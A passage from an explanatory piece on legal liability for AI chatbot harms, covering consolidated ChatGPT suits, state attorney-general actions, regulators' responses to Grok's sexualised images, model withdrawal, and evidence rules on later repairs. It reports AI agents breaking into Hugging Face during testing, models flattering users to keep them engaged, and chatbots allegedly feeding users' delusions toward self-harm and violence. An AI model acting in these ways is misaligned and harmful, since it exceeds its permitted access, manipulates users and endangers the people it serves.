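In Benoit's terms, OpenAI's answer is a denial that shifts the blame. Six months earlier, the company had accepted responsibility for how it interpreted users' feedback. The difference doesn't show that the company changed its mind. Lawyers tend to include every available defence in the first answer because defendants may lose the right to use any they leave out.

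### Where the lawsuits stood in October 2026

By early 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen similar suits in California's state courts. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court grouped them for joint handling and paused them until a judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

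The lawyers who asked for the eight cases to be grouped argued that they all involved the "same AI product (and even version)". Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations behind the request, describes the product as GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. But GPT-4o had several versions, so the people in these cases may have talked to different ones. Proving a fault in one version would not automatically prove it in another.

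The order did not decide whether anyone was at fault. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the same of coordination in general. A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The two estates sued separately, hers in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the federal judge let both cases continue because encouraging someone to harm another person raises a different question from encouraging him to harm himself.

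Courts have not settled whether ChatGPT counts as a product. If it does, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. If it is a service, they would generally have to prove carelessness. In October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, might have clarified the issue, but it settled before the court reached the merits.

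On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The eight states also cite the flattery of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Because the lawsuits concern what OpenAI told the public and how it made money, the company could not fully answer them by showing that a newer model flatters less.

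### Official action over Grok

In July 2025, the same week that Grok praised Hitler, a court in Ankara restricted access in Turkey to some of the chatbot's posts. Prosecutors had objected to replies that insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. The antisemitic posts were not the reason for the order, and the court did not decide whether the model, its instructions or the company was at fault.

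After Grok produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, authorities mostly addressed a company:

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Whom it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | X in Indonesia, X and xAI in Malaysia |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | X |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that the images stop | xAI |
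| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | X |
| Britain's data protection regulator | Opened investigations on 3 February | X's Irish company and xAI |

Malaysia's regulator complained that X had relied mainly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with risks in the tool's design. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised or introduced more safeguards. The blocks therefore produced a quick result, but they did not determine who should compensate the people in the pictures.

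X and xAI belonged to the same group but were separate legal entities with different duties. Ofcom could investigate X because British law regulates social networks. It said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of the way the law applied to chatbots. Its investigation therefore covered images the model made on X, but not identical images it made in the separate service.

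Opening an investigation does not establish fault. Later in 2026 two American states sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and New Mexico sued Musk himself. The claim against him directly challenges xAI's habit of presenting its managers as uninvolved, but the state still has to prove its allegations.

### Who answers for the agent incidents

The eight states suing OpenAI also cite the company's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The claim is against OpenAI, although the company had described much of the misconduct as its models' behaviour.

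OpenAI would struggle to reuse its defence against the Raines here, because Hugging Face had not misused the models and no customer was instructing them. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and decided to continue it.

Meta could blame Irregular, the contractor that ran its test. That may affect how the two companies divide the cost, since their contract may specify who pays. But it would not necessarily protect Meta from a claim by an outside organisation that had suffered damage and never agreed to that contract.

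### Whether withdrawing a model ends liability

Withdrawing a model does not cancel a claim for harm it has done. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Two months later, a woman sued the company, alleging that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to produce false psychological reports about her, which he then sent to her friends, family and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint.

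Retiring the model could not protect her either, because her ex-boyfriend could have kept using ChatGPT with a newer one. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered that his account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs. The judge left the question of fault for later.

Changing its name doesn't usually free a company from responsibility either, because it is still the same legal person and keeps its debts. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists "OpenAI Foundation (f/k/a OpenAI, Inc.)" among the defendants ("f/k/a" means "formerly known as"). Whether GPT-5 is the same agent as GPT-4o is more open to argument.

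A withdrawal can still affect a company's position in other ways:

- It stops new harm, and so prevents some future claims.
- It may make a request for a court order pointless, if the order would only require the company to stop offering that model. The Raines want more than that, including safeguards for minors.
- A delay can count against the company. If someone is hurt after the company has learned of a danger, it is easier to argue that it knowingly ignored the risk, which can lead to extra damages meant as punishment.

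A company facing a lawsuit also has to preserve relevant evidence. It can take a model out of service, but deleting the weights would be risky because experts could no longer run the model to see how it responds to the same conversation.

### Later repairs as evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts the common inference that a quick repair is a sign of guilt. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

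The rule exists for two main reasons. Companies might put off repairs if every repair became evidence against them. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since a careful company may improve something that was already reasonably safe.

The court may admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's testimony or, if the company disputes them, proving ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution.

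Suppose Pip, the invented chatbot, gets an update on 1 May. On 3 May it tells a user, Dana, that she can safely use a charcoal grill indoors. She does, and the fumes put her in hospital. On 10 May the company restores the previous version. Dana sues in a federal court and wants the jury to hear about the rollback.

| Why Dana mentions the rollback | Does Rule 407 keep it out? |
|---|---|
| To prove that the update was defective | Yes |
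| To prove that releasing it was careless | Yes |
| To prove that a safer version was feasible, which the company denies | No |
| To prove the same thing when the company has already accepted it | Yes |
| To prove that the company controlled the model, which it denies | No |

Even where the rule allows the evidence, the judge can exclude it, for example if it would unfairly prejudice the jury. A company can also prevent the rollback from being used to prove feasibility by admitting that it could have used the earlier version.

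That admission may weaken the company's defense considerably. A rollback restores a version that existed before the accident. Dana could show how the old version answered questions about grills in April, because that evidence doesn't concern a later repair. If those answers were safe, the jury might conclude that the update was worse without hearing that the company had removed it. A successor such as Pip 2 would be less useful to her, since it didn't exist when she was hurt.

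The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. If another user had been hurt by following the same advice on 12 May, because the rollback had not yet reached his phone, the rule would not protect the company. It had started the rollback before he was hurt, so the jury could hear that it already knew enough to remove the update.

Rule 407 protects the measure, but not everything the company says about it. "We have restored the earlier version" describes a repair, while "We should never have released the update" is an admission that Dana could try to use even if the court excluded the rollback itself.

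Many courts also distinguish between a repair and a later test that reveals the original fault. The Raines' use of the GPT-5 system card depends partly on this distinction, because they cite a measurement of GPT-4o that was published with its replacement. The federal rule would exclude the replacement itself as proof that GPT-4o was defective.

The Raines are suing in a California court, however, and state rules differ. California's rule bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence or culpable conduct but does not mention defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the families in the coordinated cases could therefore try to use OpenAI's later safety changes to prove that GPT-4o was defective, but not to prove that OpenAI was negligent. A jury hearing both claims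 would have the difficult task of considering the evidence for one and ignoring it for the other.

The difference between the state and federal rules could be clearest in the Soelberg cases. In October 2025, after both deaths, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. In the mother's case, which is in state court, her estate could offer that update as evidence of a defect. In the son's case, the federal rule would probably exclude it. Neither rule would exclude the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o as a later repair, because it came before both deaths.
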